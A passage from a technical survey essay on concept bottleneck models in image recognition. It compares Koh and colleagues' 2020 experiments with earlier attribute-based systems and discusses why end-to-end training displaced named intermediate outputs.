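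These channels are easier to read, but they mostly represent the final classes. A channel that marks buildings can show that the network had already recognized a building by that stage, but not that windows or a roof led to the decision. The supervised version used parts and materials to provide that kind of explanation. A high AUiC therefore doesn't guarantee a useful explanation.

### Units learned first and interpreted afterward

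People decide what the channels of these unsupervised bottlenecks represent only after training. Self-explaining networks, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018, also learn their own units. They compute

$$y=\sum_i \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

where *hᵢ*(*x*) is the strength of a learned unit and *θᵢ*(*x*) is its importance for the current image. Training encourages the units to retain enough information to reconstruct the image and the importance values to change slowly when the units change. A person then looks at the images that activate a unit most strongly and tries to work out what it represents.

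The formula is a weighted sum whose weights also depend on the image. If someone changes *hᵢ* from 0.2 to 1, the weights still reflect the original image. They therefore form a side channel, in the sense used for named outputs, even though the formula shows exactly how much each unit contributed.

Prototype networks compare an image with learned examples. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2018) classifies an image by how close it is to a set of prototypes, which the network can turn back into pictures. *This Looks Like That* (2019) compares parts of an image with parts of training photographs. It might assign a bird to a species partly because the bird's head resembles one in a training photograph. As with a simile classifier for noses, the comparison shows which example is similar, but not whether the similarity is in color, shape or background.

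A network that learns its units without concept labels doesn't need anyone to choose the concepts beforehand, so it could learn to recognize vintage trams even if no one had thought to include them. But Losch and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that people can interpret these units. Until someone names a unit, there is also no correct answer to check it against. A unit that responds to both car wheels and manhole covers is making a mistake if it is supposed to detect car wheels, but if it has no name, it might simply detect dark circles.

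## The concept bottleneck model of 2020 compared with its predecessors

Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model by choosing a layer, resizing it to one unit per concept, and adding a penalty whenever a unit's output differs from the concept's label. People label concepts only for the training images. Because each unit represents a named concept, its output has a correct value and a person can correct it, which isn't possible for an unnamed unit.

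The layers up to that point form the concept predictor *g*, and the later layers form the label predictor *f*. Write *L_Y* for the error on the label and *L_C* for the error added up over all concepts. The three training schemes described earlier differ in what they minimize. Independent training solves two separate problems:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_g\sum_i L_C\big(g(x_i),c_i\big),\qquad \hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i),y_i\big)$$

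Sequential training keeps the same *g* and changes only the second problem:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x_i)),y_i\big)$$

Joint training minimizes a single sum:

$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g}\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\,L_C\big(g(x_i),c_i\big)\Big]$$

Training minimizes the label loss plus the concept loss multiplied by a constant, λ. Suppose one network has a label loss of 0.5 and a concept loss of 10, and another has losses of 0.6 and 4. With λ at 0.01, the totals are 0.60 and 0.64, so the first network has the lower total despite its worse concept predictions. With λ at 1, the totals are 10.5 and 4.6, so the second network's is lower. As λ approaches zero, the result is an ordinary network.

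### Accuracy on knees and birds

The knee data contain 36,369 X-ray observations from 4,172 patients. Severity runs from 0 to 3, and the ten concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. For the bird data, *f* is a single linear layer that takes the 112 attribute scores as input.

The table gives errors, so lower is better. The knee figures are root mean square errors, and the bird figures are the share of wrong answers. The concept errors for the standard network come from linear probes that Koh and colleagues fitted after training.

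| Model | Knee severity | Bird species | Knee concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 | 0.093 |
| Standard, no narrow layer | 0.443 | 0.173 | | |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 0.162 | | |

The standard network had the same narrow layer as the bottleneck models, but its units were not trained to match concepts. Removing that layer barely changed the error, so the layer's 112 units were enough to identify a bird. Requiring the units to match named attributes raised the error by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by 6.8 with sequential training.

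The multitask network, which used the concepts only as an extra training target, had the lowest species error. It used the same concept labels as the joint model, so the 3.7-point gap between them is probably the best estimate of how much the bottleneck increased error on birds.

Koh and colleagues described these results more favorably in the conference version of the paper, where they called the sequential and independent models "slightly worse" on birds and reported "little trade-off". "Slightly" understates the difference, since those models made 37 to 39 percent more errors than the standard network. In a revised version, Koh and colleagues acknowledged "some trade-off" for the birds.

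On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck models did better than the standard network. The sequential model, trained on about a quarter of the data, matched a standard network trained on all of it. But the multitask network's error differed from the joint model's by no more than the variation between training runs, so much of the gain may come from the concept labels rather than the bottleneck.

The knee task also suits the design unusually well, because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. Radiologists had assessed most of the concepts only in patients who had at some point reached the standard X-ray threshold for arthritis in at least one knee. The dataset's users filled in zeros for everyone else, so those zeros partly reflect the grade. Koh and colleagues also dropped eight concepts that were nearly always absent, after finding that they worsened the severity predictions.

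To explain when a bottleneck helps, they analyzed a simple case in which the image has *d* measurements, the *k* concepts are noisy linear functions of them, and the label is a noisy linear function of the concepts. With unlimited training data, the excess error is the part of the error that better training could still remove. Its ratio satisfies

$$\frac{\text{excess error, independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error, standard}}\;\le\;1-\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_C^2}$$

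Here σ²_Y and σ²_C are the variances of the noise in the label and in the concepts. With ten concepts, 1,000 measurements, label noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the bound is 0.10. Swapping the two noise levels raises it to 0.91. A bottleneck therefore helps most when there are few concepts and people label them more reliably than the final answer. The analysis assumes that the label depends on the image only through the listed concepts, so it doesn't cover cases where the list is incomplete.

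### Concept labels shared by a whole species

All bird images of the same species share the same concept labels, which were set by majority vote. A concept error of 3 percent is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears that each score measures the concept it is named after. Koh and colleagues used these labels because untrained workers had disagreed about many attributes, such as whether a belly was "red" or "rufous".

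A program that recognizes the species and looks up its 112 attributes in a table, without measuring any of them, could have about the same concept error as the joint model. If it got the species wrong in 20 percent of images, and the wrong species differed from the right one in 17 attributes on average, its concept error would be 0.2 × 17/112, or 0.030, compared with 0.031 for the joint model.

Under this assumption, the same lookup applied to the standard network, which makes fewer species errors, would give an attribute error of about 0.027, well below the linear probe's 0.093. The standard network may therefore contain attribute information that a linear probe recovers poorly.

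The knee comparison is more convincing because radiologists labeled individual X-rays. The average correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.84 for the bottleneck models and 0.72 for the best probe.

### Correcting the concepts

For the intervention tests, Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing predicted concepts with the labels in the dataset. On the knee data, they corrected concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting just two concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

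A single radiologist provided most of these concept labels, while at least two read each X-ray to set the severity grade. The group took this to suggest that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but did not test the idea with radiologists.

The effect of correcting concepts depended on how the parts were trained. The independent model had slightly higher error than the others without corrections, but the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected. Its *f* had learned from true concept values, which are what an expert supplies. In a joint model with λ at 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error. As in the duck example, the weights had been fitted to concept scores that didn't match the concepts they were named after.

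The same λ of 0.01 had worked for the birds. Because the formula adds up the concept errors, the 112 bird concepts get a combined weight of about 1.1, while the ten knee concepts get 0.1. This may explain part of the difference.

Koh and colleagues found that replacing the three layers of *f* with a single linear layer, which is easier to understand, made corrections on the knee data less effective, even though accuracy without corrections was similar. They could not explain this result.

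Correcting attributes in the bird data required more arbitrary choices. In the sequential and joint models, *f* receives raw scores, and no particular raw score means "true", so the researchers used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "true" and the 5th for "false". They also corrected related attributes together, so that one answer about wing color set every wing-color score. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups, chosen in random order.

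Converting the joint model's scores to probabilities made corrections work better, but raised its error without corrections from 0.199 to 0.224.

According to the paper's appendix, the corrected value was 0 for any attribute not visible in the photograph, but in training, a crow with its wings out of view still had the value 1 for "black wing". These corrections could therefore cause errors in *f*'s predictions, which may have made interventions look less useful than they are. The simulated expert's perfect knowledge of every visible attribute had the opposite effect.

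### Birds on the wrong background

In another experiment, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. During training, each species had its own type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. For testing, they shuffled these pairings. The standard network then misclassified 62.7 percent of the birds, while the three bottleneck models misclassified between 48.2 and 49.6 percent.

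Their explanation is that several species share an attribute such as "black wing", so it appears against several backgrounds, while each species appears against only one. Jayaraman and colleagues had used similar reasoning when they trained related attributes together to separate them from their context.

The bottleneck models still misclassified almost half the birds, and their concept error roughly doubled to about 7 percent. The pasting may have caused part of this increase, but the concept scores probably also depended on the background. The group calls this a "toy experiment" and doesn't expect every list of concepts to provide the same protection.

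### Three senses of anticipation

Koh and colleagues present the architecture as an old idea and refer to the face and animal systems of 2009 as earlier versions of concept bottleneck models. An earlier system could have anticipated the 2020 paper in its architecture, its purpose or its findings. It may have made its decision using only named scores, been designed to let people inspect and correct a prediction, or shown in experiments, for instance, that correct concept values improve the answer.

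| Earlier system | Same architecture | Same purpose | Same finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face attributes, 2009 | Nearly; six other inputs | No; verification and search | Partly; high accuracy for its time |
| Unseen animals, 2009 | Yes | No; learning without examples | No; a different task |
| Object Bank, 2010 | Yes, with 44,604 scores | No; robust scene recognition | Partly; true object labels did far better |
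| Bird questions, 2010–2014 | No; the image has its own path | Yes | Yes; people's answers raised accuracy |
| Text bottleneck, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Partly; human-written text did better |
| Semantic layer, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Partly; little accuracy lost |

Before 2018, none of these systems combined the architecture with the purpose.

Lampert and colleagues' animal system resembles independent training especially closely because it linked attributes to animals using a table of true attribute values. It also used one set of attribute labels per species, as Koh and colleagues did for birds.

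The 2014 bird experiments by Branson and colleagues had the most similar findings. Their automatic programs ranked in much the same order on the same collection of birds. Direct prediction helped by attributes ranked first, and separately trained attributes ranked last. By 2020, stronger networks had narrowed the gap between direct prediction and jointly trained attributes from ten points to 2.4, but the order had not changed.

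Marcos and colleagues had also found in 2019 that joint training predicted landscape beauty better than a fixed attribute network. But no earlier experiment discussed here showed that the most accurate training scheme could differ from the one that responds best to corrections.

### Were interventions new?

Koh and colleagues call the ability to intervene on concept bottleneck models "previously-unexplored". Two earlier lines of work count against this description.

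The bird system of 2010 recomputed its answer after a person supplied an attribute value, and its developers measured how much this improved accuracy. A later version, in which people clicked on body parts, was even closer to the 2020 model, because each click corrected an intermediate value that the program had predicted and would use again. Koh and colleagues don't cite this system, and they list choosing concepts by expected information gain as future work, although the 2010 system already chose its questions that way.

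The semantic layer of 2019 is a more direct precedent. Losch and colleagues intervened in exactly the sense used here when they removed the evidence for buildings or cars across the entire validation set. They called this a sanity check and suggested also testing whether adding evidence would correct a wrong result. A year earlier, Bucher and colleagues had edited two answers by hand and repeated an image search. The 2020 paper lists both systems among recent networks with concept bottlenecks, so researchers had already intervened on models that it places in this category.

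There is a good case that the 2020 model's intervention experiments were new. The 2010 system weighed a user's answer as evidence instead of overwriting a named prediction. Clicks corrected a location rather than an attribute. Losch and colleagues deleted correct evidence to see whether the output got worse, which tests a model but doesn't help anyone use it. The edited image search was a single example. None of these experiments replaced wrong concept scores with right ones, a few at a time, and measured the accuracy of the final label under different ways of training.

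The 2020 experiments also produced results that the earlier ones gave no reason to expect, such as a joint model performing worse when given the true concept values. "Previously-unexplored" fairly describes this systematic study of corrections, but it is too broad for interventions in general.

### Later variants and their precedents

Labeling concepts for every training image is expensive. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) starts with a trained network and does not retrain it. It represents each concept as a fixed direction in the network's activations and trains a simple classifier on images' scores along these directions. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) explains that one way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations of images without the concept from those of images with it. Another way is to train a linear probe.

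Like the 2022 design, the 2019 semantic layer obtains *g* by freezing the network, fitting linear concept detectors to one layer, and passing on only their scores. For *f*, Losch and colleagues kept and retrained the network's remaining layers, while the 2022 design uses an interpretable predictor. Losch and colleagues cited Object Bank as an earlier example of classifying from a fixed set of detectors.

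If the concepts aren't enough to match the original network, the 2022 paper adds a residual, a second predictor that works directly from the activations *a*:

$$y=f(\hat c)+r(a)$$

Training first learns the concepts and *f*, then holds them fixed while fitting *r* to make up for what they miss. In the blackbird example from the first section, the crow scored 1.6 and the blackbird 1.25. Suppose a residual adds 6 to the crow's score, making it 7.6. Correcting "red shoulder patch" from 0.10 to 1 still lowers the crow's score by 2.7 and raises the blackbird's by 2.7, as it did without the residual. But the crow now has 4.9 and the blackbird 3.95, so the answer remains "crow".

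*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested such residuals on datasets where plain post-hoc models had responded poorly to interventions. The residuals improved average performance slightly but had no significant effect on how quickly corrections helped. This is unsurprising, because the residual in the formula doesn't change when someone edits a concept.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* describes another version, in which a single classifier receives both the concept scores and the activations. Kumar and colleagues similarly trained one classifier on face attributes and similes together in 2009, using the similes to capture what the attribute names left out. In both cases, the weight given to a named score depends on the other inputs used in training. The 2022 residual has the same aim as the simile classifiers but works differently, because a user can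 drop *r* and keep the original bottleneck unchanged.

Other similarities are superficial. Concept embedding models, which *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (2023) ranked as the most accurate interpretable designs of their time, represent each concept by many numbers instead of one. A simile such as "a nose like this person's" also covered several scores, but each score came from a classifier trained on that comparison, whereas the individual numbers in an embedding have no such training target. A shopper who asks for a "more formal" shoe changes the description of what to find, while an intervention corrects the model's description of an image it already has.

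### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent work continues to treat lost accuracy as a problem for strict bottlenecks. According to the 2025 comparison of concept methods, a residual connection preserves the original network's performance but makes the model less faithful to the bottleneck. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) extends the post-hoc approach, and *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses residual connections again. The 2026 paper includes tests on versions of its datasets with deliberately incomplete concept sets, where a strict bottleneck can lose the most accuracy.

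Some strict designs report competitive results, including the text-only caption bottleneck of 2026. This is compatible with continued interest in residuals, because the performance gap between bottleneck models and unrestricted networks depends on the concepts as much as on the network. In the 2020 experiments, the bottleneck ranged from a small advantage on knees, where the concepts define the grade, to a deficit of almost seven points on birds. Any claim that concept bottleneck models now match unrestricted networks therefore needs to specify the task, the list of concepts, and whether any information bypasses them.

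## Why end-to-end training displaced named intermediate outputs

Most research groups had stopped building recognition systems around named outputs years before 2020, when the joint bottleneck model still made more errors on birds than an unrestricted network. There are five plausible explanations for the shift. A list of names may leave out information that the decision needs. Researchers may have blamed named outputs for problems caused by weak image features and by training stages separately. Attribute labels may have cost too much. Networks may have learned nameable properties without being trained on labels for them. Researchers may have cared mainly about accuracy. All five could be true, but they predict different results when one part of a system changes and the rest stays fixed.

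### Information that the names leave out

An output computed from an image can't contain more information about the label than the image does. This is the data-processing inequality. If a network computes a hidden layer *h* from the image *x*, and the named outputs *c* from *h*, then

$$I(y;c)\;\le\;I(y;h)\;\le\;I(y;x)$$

where *I*(*y*; *c*) = *H*(*y*) − *H*(*y* | *c*) is the number of bits by which knowing *c* reduces uncertainty about the label *y*.

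Suppose a collection has four equally common bird species, and two of them have identical attribute lists because their only visible difference, a slightly thicker bill, isn't on the list. Correct yes-or-no attributes identify the species of half the birds and leave two candidates for the other half, so on average they supply 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify a species. Using only these attributes, the best possible classifier has to guess between the two matching species and gets 75 percent right. A photograph that shows the bill supplies all 2 bits and allows 100 percent accuracy. If *K* equally common species have only *n* different attribute lists, accuracy can't exceed *n*/*K*, however much data the final classifier learns from.

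*On the Relationship between Visual Attributes and Convolutional Networks* (Escorcia, Niebles and Ghanem, 2015) cites early evidence of such a loss from Farhadi and colleagues, who found that attributes worked less well for recognizing objects than the hand-designed features used to predict them.

The data processing inequality applies to every layer, whether or not its outputs have names. FaceNet reduces a photograph of a face to 128 unnamed numbers and loses a great deal of information, most of it irrelevant to identity. The inequality shows that a named layer can lose useful information, but it takes an experiment to show that a named layer loses more than an unnamed one.

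### One network, with and without names

The last layer of the 2012 ImageNet network has 1,000 outputs named for object categories, and the layer before it has 4,096 unnamed outputs. Escorcia and colleagues trained linear SVMs on each layer to detect 25 attributes, such as "furry" and "striped", so the object categories were the named intermediate outputs and the attributes were the final task. The area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 50 percent, was 87.7 percent for the hidden layer and 86.9 percent for the class scores. For textures, the class scores did better, with 85.5 percent against 83.9.

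Scene recognition provides a harder test. Dixit, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Scene Classification With Semantic Fisher Vectors*, described a scene by the objects that an ImageNet network recognized in small patches of the picture. The method has four steps:

1. The network scores each patch for all 1,000 ImageNet categories. In a bedroom, some patches score high for "day bed" and others for "window screen".
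2. The program compresses each patch's scores to 500 numbers, using the directions in which patches vary most.
3. It fits a mixture of bell-shaped groups to the patches of the training images, so that patches with similar scores fall into the same group.
4. For a new image, it records how far the patches in each group lie from that group's center. A linear SVM classifies the scene from these differences.

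The record for group *k* is

$$v_k=\frac{1}{n\sqrt{w_k}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{ik}\,\frac{s_i-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here *sᵢ* contains the compressed scores of patch *i*, *n* is the number of patches, and *pᵢₖ* is the probability that patch *i* belongs to group *k*. The group has center μ*ₖ*, spread σ*ₖ* and a share *wₖ* of all patches. If a group has a center of 3 and a spread of 1 on one of the compressed scores, and an image has three patches in that group scoring 3, 4 and 5, their average difference from the center is 1.

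Dixit, Li and Vasconcelos applied this type of encoding to several layers of the same network in *Semantic Fisher Scores for Task Transfer* (2019). The table gives accuracy on MIT Indoor.

| What the encoding receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SIFT features, no network | 60.0% |
| Last convolutional layer | 61.4% |
| Last hidden layer | 65.1% |
| Class scores | 68.5% |
| Class probabilities | 55.3% |
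| Logarithms of class probabilities | 67.7% |

The named class scores did 3.4 points better than the hidden layer from which the network computes them. They can't contain more information than that layer, so their form must be easier for this encoding and classifier to use.

Converting the scores to probabilities lowers accuracy by 13 points, even though the softmax function discards only a constant added to all 1,000 scores. The encoding uses ordinary distances, so differences between small probabilities barely affect it. Two patches with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 for "quilt" differ by only 0.009, but the logarithms differ by 2.3, as much as for 0.05 and 0.5. The survey *Deep Learning for Scene Classification* (2021) also describes probabilities as more abstract and semantic than hidden features but difficult to encode well.

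Naming the outputs therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least when there are very many of them. The largest version of the system scores up to 1,000 patches for 1,000 categories, which gives up to a million numbers, compared with about 786,000 in a 512 by 512 pixel color image. A bottleneck this wide excludes very little, and weak "quilt" scores on bare walls can carry information, as weak "sailboat" scores did in Object Bank. The birds' 112 attributes are much more restrictive, and with those, Koh and colleagues found a loss of accuracy when they compared the same kind of network with and without named units.

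### Weak features and stages trained apart

If poor features were the main problem, a design with named outputs should recover once it has better features. Dixit and colleagues blame the limited success of earlier object-based scene classifiers partly on "semantic noise", meaning unreliable scores from detectors built on SIFT or HOG. Attribute classifiers had the same weakness. In the comparison by Escorcia and colleagues, an earlier system with hand-designed features scored 63.4 percent on "spotted" and "striped", not far above guessing, while activations from the ImageNet network gave 86.7 percent. The average over 20 attributes rose from 80.8 to 89.0 percent.

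With good object scores, classifying scenes through named objects could even beat a network trained directly on scenes. That network learned from Places, a collection of 2.4 million scene photographs. "Fine-tuned" means training continued on the benchmark's own images.

| Network design | Trained on scenes | Trained on scenes, fine-tuned | Object scores | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012 design) | 68.2% | 72.2% | 75.3% | 80.5% |
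| VGG | 79.5% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 88.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.1% | 82.6% | 84.0% | 88.1% |

The two systems differ in more than whether their outputs have names. The object-based system encodes hundreds of patches at three sizes, while the scene network describes the whole picture at once, and part of the advantage probably comes from the patches. The last column also supports the argument about lost information, because adding unnamed scene features improved accuracy by four to seven points. The object scores, as encoded, had therefore missed useful information, which Dixit and colleagues suggest includes the placement of objects relative to one another.

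Training the stages together helped much less than better features did. The object-score results above come from a version in which training on the scene error updates the object network and the encoding as well as the final classifier. This added 1.7 points for AlexNet and 0.6 for ResNet-50 compared with keeping the stages fixed. The published figures for VGG are inconsistent, with a gain of 1.2 points in one comparison and a loss of 0.1 in another.

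Joint training also weakens the connection between a score and its name. The objective in the 2019 system penalizes scene errors and keeps the encoding mathematically consistent, but it no longer includes object labels. The "quilt" output could therefore become a general bedroom detector, although the object network trains at only a hundredth of the final layer's learning rate.

Romera-Paredes and Torr's *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach to Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) shows that training for class recognition can make named outputs less accurate at predicting their attributes. Their method learns attribute weights that make it easier to recognize classes, including classes with no training images. On a scene dataset, it beat the best earlier result by 9.6 percent. When they used the same weights to predict attributes, average precision was 68.5 percent, compared with 79.4 percent for classifiers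 trained on each attribute. On Lampert and colleagues' animal dataset, the figures were 50.7 and 57.0 percent. Romera-Paredes and Torr suggest that the method neglects attributes that are unreliable or don't help to separate the classes. So when end-to-end training improves a design with named outputs, some of the improvement can come from no longer requiring those outputs to measure the named attributes accurately.

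Weak features can't fully explain why attribute bottlenecks performed worse than direct classification, because better features also help models without named intermediate outputs. In bird classification, deep networks narrowed the gap between the two approaches but didn't close it.

### The price of attribute labels

An image needs one class label but a separate judgment for every attribute. Labeling ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs with 25 attributes would take 30 million judgments. Kumar and colleagues paid four cents for each confirmed face label. At that rate, the attribute labels would cost $1.2 million and the class labels $48,000. The comparison is rough, since picking one of 1,000 categories is harder than answering yes or no. But Escorcia and colleagues had attribute labels for only 9,600 ImageNet pictures, less than 1 percent of the number with class labels.

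The list of attributes can also change after labeling. *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet* (2021) argues that a classifier with fixed attributes doesn't suit online shops, whose attributes change frequently. It instead looks for colors and textures in the hidden layers of a network trained on ImageNet.

Large attribute collections were possible. Ouyang's *Learning Deep Representation* (2015) introduced one with more than 300 attributes for about 180,000 samples from 494 object classes. Lampert and colleagues reduced the labeling work by describing whole species instead of individual images, which took only 4,250 values for all their animals. The scene classifiers of 2015 could use a thousand object names without extra labeling because a network had already learned them.

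The bird experiments are the strongest evidence against labeling cost as the main cause. The dataset already included attribute labels, and predicting species directly still worked better than going through the attributes. Cost does help explain why nobody built an attribute bottleneck at the scale of ImageNet.

### Nameable units that nobody trained

Networks might not need a layer of named outputs if they develop similar outputs on their own. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) reported that networks trained only to classify scenes contained units that respond to particular objects. A single network could therefore recognize a scene and locate objects in it in one pass, whereas Object Bank had needed a separate detector for each object.

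*Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (Sun, Wang and Tang, 2014) reported a similar result for DeepID2+, a network trained to identify people and to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Units in its higher layers became highly selective for individual people and for identity-related attributes, although the training used no attribute labels. The network also stayed accurate when the researchers reduced each unit's response to on or off.

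Finding units that each respond to one nameable concept is a stronger result than decoding an attribute from a whole layer. Suppose one unit, *h*₁, responds to dogs and another, *h*₂, to wheels. If we replace them with (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2 and (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/√2, each new unit responds to both dogs and wheels. A linear classifier can still recover "dog" exactly by adding the two and dividing by √2, because the layer holds the same information, but neither new unit matches a single concept.

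Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used this fact as a test in *Network Dissection*. They compared individual units with a large collection of labeled objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colors, and checked whether random mixtures of units matched those concepts equally well. The follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes that real units are significantly more interpretable than random mixtures. Training therefore tends to line up some units with concepts people can name. But the match can be loose. On Losch and colleagues' measure, a street-scene network's own channels matched concepts much less well than channels trained on concept labels.

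Researchers adopted the 2012 network for its accuracy and found the object and attribute units two years later. That discovery can't be why they stopped using named layers, though it may have made them less inclined to return to them.

### Decoding a property and using it

A network can contain information about fur without using it to recognize dogs. Suppose *h*₁ responds to muzzles and *h*₂ to fur, and the dog score is 3*h*₁. A classifier fitted to *h*₂ detects fur perfectly, but setting *h*₂ to zero does not change the dog score.

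The opposite mistake is also possible. If nearly every furry animal in the pictures has a muzzle, a "furry" classifier may rely on *h*₁, which encodes muzzles. Setting *h*₁ to zero then ruins dog recognition, and it looks as though the network used fur to recognize dogs when it actually used muzzles.

Escorcia and colleagues tested both decoding and use. They recorded all of the network's roughly 660,000 activations for each image, and for attribute *j* chose weights to

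$$\text{minimize}\quad\sum_i\,(w_j\cdot x_i-l_{ij})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert w_j\rVert_1\le\mu$$

where *xᵢ* contains the activations for image *i*, and *l_ij* is 1 if the image has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The constraint limits the sum of the absolute weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. The activations with nonzero weights are that attribute's "attribute-centric nodes".

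About 1.2 percent of the nodes were enough to reproduce the labels almost perfectly. On its own, this is weak evidence that the network encodes attributes, because a classifier with 660,000 activations to choose from can fit 9,600 images in many ways. The 89.0 percent score on held-out images is much stronger evidence. Colors relied on early layers more than other attributes did, while the nodes for textures such as "furry" and "wooden" were mostly in later layers.

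However, the 1,000 class scores alone reached 86.9 percent. A classifier that receives a high score for "retriever" can predict "furry" without separate evidence of fur, so much of the decodable attribute information may result from recognizing the object rather than help produce that recognition.

To test whether the network uses the attribute nodes, the researchers set them to zero and measured object recognition. This reduced performance more than removing the same number of random nodes from each layer, in some cases by more than 20 percent. The classes most affected were ones that fit the removed attributes. Without the nodes for "black", "brown" and "furry", performance fell most for indris (a kind of lemur), followed by Chesapeake Bay retrievers, and rose slightly for bathtubs. Without those for "gray", "metallic" and "shiny", it fell sharply for police vans and hardly at all for hamsters.

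This is evidence that the nodes matter, but it doesn't show that they matter because they represent attributes. The method selected them for being informative, while the random nodes used for comparison may be inactive in most images. A better control would remove nodes that are equally useful for telling objects apart but unrelated to the attributes. The search for attribute nodes also included the class scores. If the researchers removed those too, setting the retriever score to zero would directly prevent the answer "retriever", whether or not the network uses fur to recognize retrievers. Escorcia and colleagues conclude only that the nodes play an important role, "not necessarily by themselves".

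### Attributes as a teacher

If deep features already contain the attributes, attribute labels should add little to training. Sharmanska and Quadrianto (2017), in *In the Era of Deep Convolutional Features*, tested this with learning using privileged information, a method in which the model receives attributes for its training images but not for new ones.

The attributes help the program judge which training images are easy and which are hard. An ordinary SVM can choose each image's shortfall ξ*ᵢ* freely. One of the methods in the chapter, SVM+, calculates the shortfall from the attributes *aᵢ* instead:

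$$\xi_i = w^{*}\cdot a_i + b^{*},\qquad \xi_i\ge 0$$

Training learns *w*\* and *b*\* along with the image classifier. If an animal's attributes suggest that it is an unusual example, the program can allow it a larger shortfall instead of distorting the boundary to fit it. A second method first trains a classifier on the attributes, then uses the results to weight each image. *Learning to Rank Using Privileged Information* (Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, 2013) had introduced two methods of this kind before deep features became standard.

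When deep features described the image, attributes did not improve the program's decisions about whether an object was present. They did help it judge how easy or difficult the object was to spot, which is a more ambiguous task.

We would expect the first result if the features already contained everything useful in the attributes. But these methods use attributes mainly as a guide to difficulty, which may discard much of what an attribute conveys about an object. That would also explain why the attributes helped most when the question was difficulty itself. The features were also fixed in these experiments. Attribute labels sometimes help when they can change the features. For example, Koh and colleagues' multitask network had the lowest error on birds. Sharmanska and Quadrianto also cite an improvement in object detection from training features on attributes, but warn that it depended on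 first grouping the attributes into types. Attribute labels were still useful in 2017, but a model no longer had to base its decision on predicted attributes to benefit from them.

### What researchers were rewarded for

Benchmarks ranked systems by the accuracy of their final answers, and few designers had promised explanations, so a group that dropped named outputs and gained two points had a better result to publish. PiCoDes replaced categories with unnamed bits for this reason. Even the semantic Fisher vector, which owes its accuracy to 1,000 named scores, immediately combines them into 500 numbers without individual names.

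Interest in explanation grew later. The 2017 follow-up to *Network Dissection* presents its results as a step toward more explainable AI systems and acknowledges funding from an explainable-AI program at DARPA, the US defense research agency. One grant is weak evidence of a general change, and testing for one properly would require records of what reviewers and funders asked for in 2012 and 2018.

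A preference for accuracy also can't explain the displacement alone. If designs with named intermediate outputs had been more accurate, the same preference would have kept them in use, as it did for face verification in 2009. The preference does explain why a difference of a few points of accuracy was enough to displace them, and why nobody weighed the loss of names against that difference.

### Changes that came together

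Experiments that hold a network fixed separate the effect of names from the effect of features fairly well. Replacing hidden features with a thousand object scores lowered accuracy by less than a point in one test and raised it by more than three in another. Losch and colleagues inserted a layer of 70 concepts at a favorable position with almost no loss. A short list of concepts applied to the whole image, just before a simple classifier, reduced accuracy. The damage therefore depended on how much information the named layer could pass on and how much processing came after it, rather than on the use of names.

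The reasons for the improvement in features are harder to separate, but some comparisons vary one factor. With ImageNet training and named object scores held constant, switching from AlexNet to ResNet-50 raised accuracy on MIT Indoor from 75.3 to 84.0 percent. Changing the training data had a larger effect in another experiment by Dixit and colleagues, who fed object scores into a large stack of fully connected layers. The stack reached 33 percent when trained on MIT Indoor's 5,360 training images, while the best version trained on the 2.4 million images in Places reached 70.6 percent.

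But the 2012 network differed from the systems it displaced in three ways at once, with more labeled images, more layers and joint training. Separating the effects of these changes would require training a bank of object detectors and a network with unnamed intermediate outputs on the same 1.2 million images, with the same depth and number of outputs, each both in stages and end to end. No experiment discussed here did this, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the 21-point gap between Object Bank and the plain OverFeat features.

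Emergent units and the preference for accuracy are also hard to tell apart as causes, since both predict that researchers would stop building named layers. The preference for accuracy fits better with what happened after 2017. By then, researchers knew that networks develop nameable units. Several groups that wanted explanations, including De Fauw and colleagues and Losch and colleagues, still built layers with prescribed names, evidently because units found after training didn't meet that need.
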